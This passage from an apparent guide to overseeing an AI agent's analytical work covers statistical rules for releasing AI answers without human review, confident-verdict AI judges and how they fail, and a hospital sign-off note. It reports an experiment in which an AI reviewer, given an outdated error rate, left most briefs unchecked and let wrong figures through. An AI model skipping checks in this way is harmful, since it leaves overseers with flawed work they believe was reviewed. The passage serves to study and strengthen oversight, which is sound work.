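3. For each rule, the group calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. It approves a rule only if that is very unlikely, and then uses the approved rule that seems to release the most work.
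4. A person handles every answer that the rule does not release. If no rule qualifies, a person handles everything.

With a limit of 5% and a confidence level of 90%, the chance of choosing a rule that releases more than 5% wrong answers is at most 10%. This holds even if the second model is a poor judge, because the experts' grades decide which rules qualify. But the limit applies to the average, so most of the errors could still come from one ward.

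A single rule would need 45 correct answers in a row to qualify at this level. If 30 candidate rules shared the 10% risk equally, each would need 112. Good rules can therefore fail for lack of evidence. On a set of hard financial questions, one rule released answers that were wrong only 1.5% of the time in the pilot data. Yet with 800 expert grades, the method never approved it in 30 repetitions at a 5% limit, and approved it in 22 of the 30 at a 10% limit.

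The guarantee holds only if both models and their settings stay the same, the pilot tasks are independent and come from the same mix as later ones, and the experts' grades are right. A model update, a new template for the nurses' notes or a new ward with different patients would break it. After any such change, a person should handle every score again until a new pilot is complete. Since some changes go unannounced, the group should also keep grading a random sample of released scores.

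A 5% limit may be far too high for some work. In Lijo's simple model of checking, review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below

average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it)

If checking an answer takes 5 minutes, fixing an error takes 10, and missing one loses 600, checking saves time on average when the error rate is above 5/590, or 0.85%. By the rule of three, the group would need to check about 350 answers without finding an error before it could stop reviewing.

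### Accepting an AI judge's confident verdicts

A cheaper approach is to let an AI judge decide when it is confident and pass the other cases to a stronger judge. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this with JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and probabilities but no explanation. They accepted JEV's choice between two answers if its confidence was at least 90%, and otherwise asked GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the combination was right 93.4% of the time and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 Astra alone, which was right 92.5% of the time.

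The weakness of this approach is that nobody reviews confident errors. When JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 1.8% of ordinary pairs and 5.7% of pairs that required harder reasoning. On another set, the rate was 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborately written. JEV did worst on prose with no source to check it against, where it agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, close to chance, with an average confidence of 91%. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, agreed only 56% of the time, so passing those cases to it would hardly have helped.

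A threshold that works on one kind of task can also fail on another. Li and colleagues chose one threshold using 96 pairs, only 32 of them from the harder benchmark, and the combination scored 4.8 points below the stronger judge on that benchmark. In a later test, they set a separate threshold for each of two new kinds of task, using about 100 labelled pairs for each. The combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, but it had to pass on 74% of the cases.

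The two methods also have different goals. Cho and Sun limit the share of released answers that experts would call wrong, whereas Li and colleagues try to stay close to a stronger model's accuracy, however high or low that is. The hospital group could use Li and colleagues' method to sort severity scores for review, but should not use it to decide whether the comparison group is fair, because that question is more like the prose with no source, where a judge's confidence means almost nothing.

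### Going back to see what happened

Some work that nobody can check today becomes easier to judge in six months. Before it acts, the group should write down what it expects and set a date to check. For the trial, it might predict that 12% of programme patients and 15% of the others will return within 30 days. It should also decide in advance which results would count as a miss. With 2,000 programme patients, chance can easily move their rate by 1.4 points either way, so a rate of 13% would not show that the prediction was wrong.

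If the group later expands the programme to more hospitals in a random order, it could compare the hospitals that have joined with those still waiting.

People planning later reviews should then use the results to correct their estimates. Suppose that over 40 similar jobs, reviewers caught three bad comparison groups and later events exposed six more. At least nine in 40 were bad, close to the original estimate of 25%, but reviewers caught at most a third of them rather than the half originally estimated. Missed errors would occur in at least 15% of jobs, so at 500 units each, the expected loss from bad comparison groups after review would be at least 75 units per job instead of 62.5. The record has to include errors found during review, since counting only those that emerged later would make the agent look more reliable than it is. It will still leave out errors that nobody discovers.

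An outdated error rate can do more harm than having none. Lijo ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer checked every brief and let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, it left 29 of 40 briefs unchecked, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time estimates in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work. Adding a warning that the stated rate was unverified hardly helped. The reviewer was a single model following stated time estimates, so people may behave differently, but the group should date every error rate it passes to a reviewer.

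### The sign-off note

The person who makes the decision should record it in a short note that someone else could use to reopen it. The list of unchecked parts matters most, because later readers will tend to assume that a signed-off analysis was checked throughout. If the 12-hour review had found no errors, the hospital group's note might read:

On [date], [name] decided to restrict use of the agent's work. We will not expand the programme yet, and will first run a trial with 4,000 patients, half of them chosen at random to join. We reviewed the agent's report, code and data [model version and date of each]. A clinician spent 1 hour checking the definition of readmission, an epidemiologist spent 3 hours on the exclusion rule, and a second epidemiologist spent 8 hours on the comparison group. They found no errors, but we expect the last check to miss about half of bad comparison groups. We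 did not check the code's arithmetic, whether the prose matches the tables, or whether the citations support the text. The records do not show who has family at home, so we could not check whether the groups differ in this. If we expanded now, the remaining expected loss would be about 103 units, 71 of them from the comparison group, based on our own guesses about error rates. We predict that 12% of programme patients and 15% of the others will return within 30 days, and we will compare this with the results in six months. We will reopen the decision sooner if someone finds an error in the code, the definition of readmission changes, or the first-contact date in the nurses' call log turns out to be wrong.
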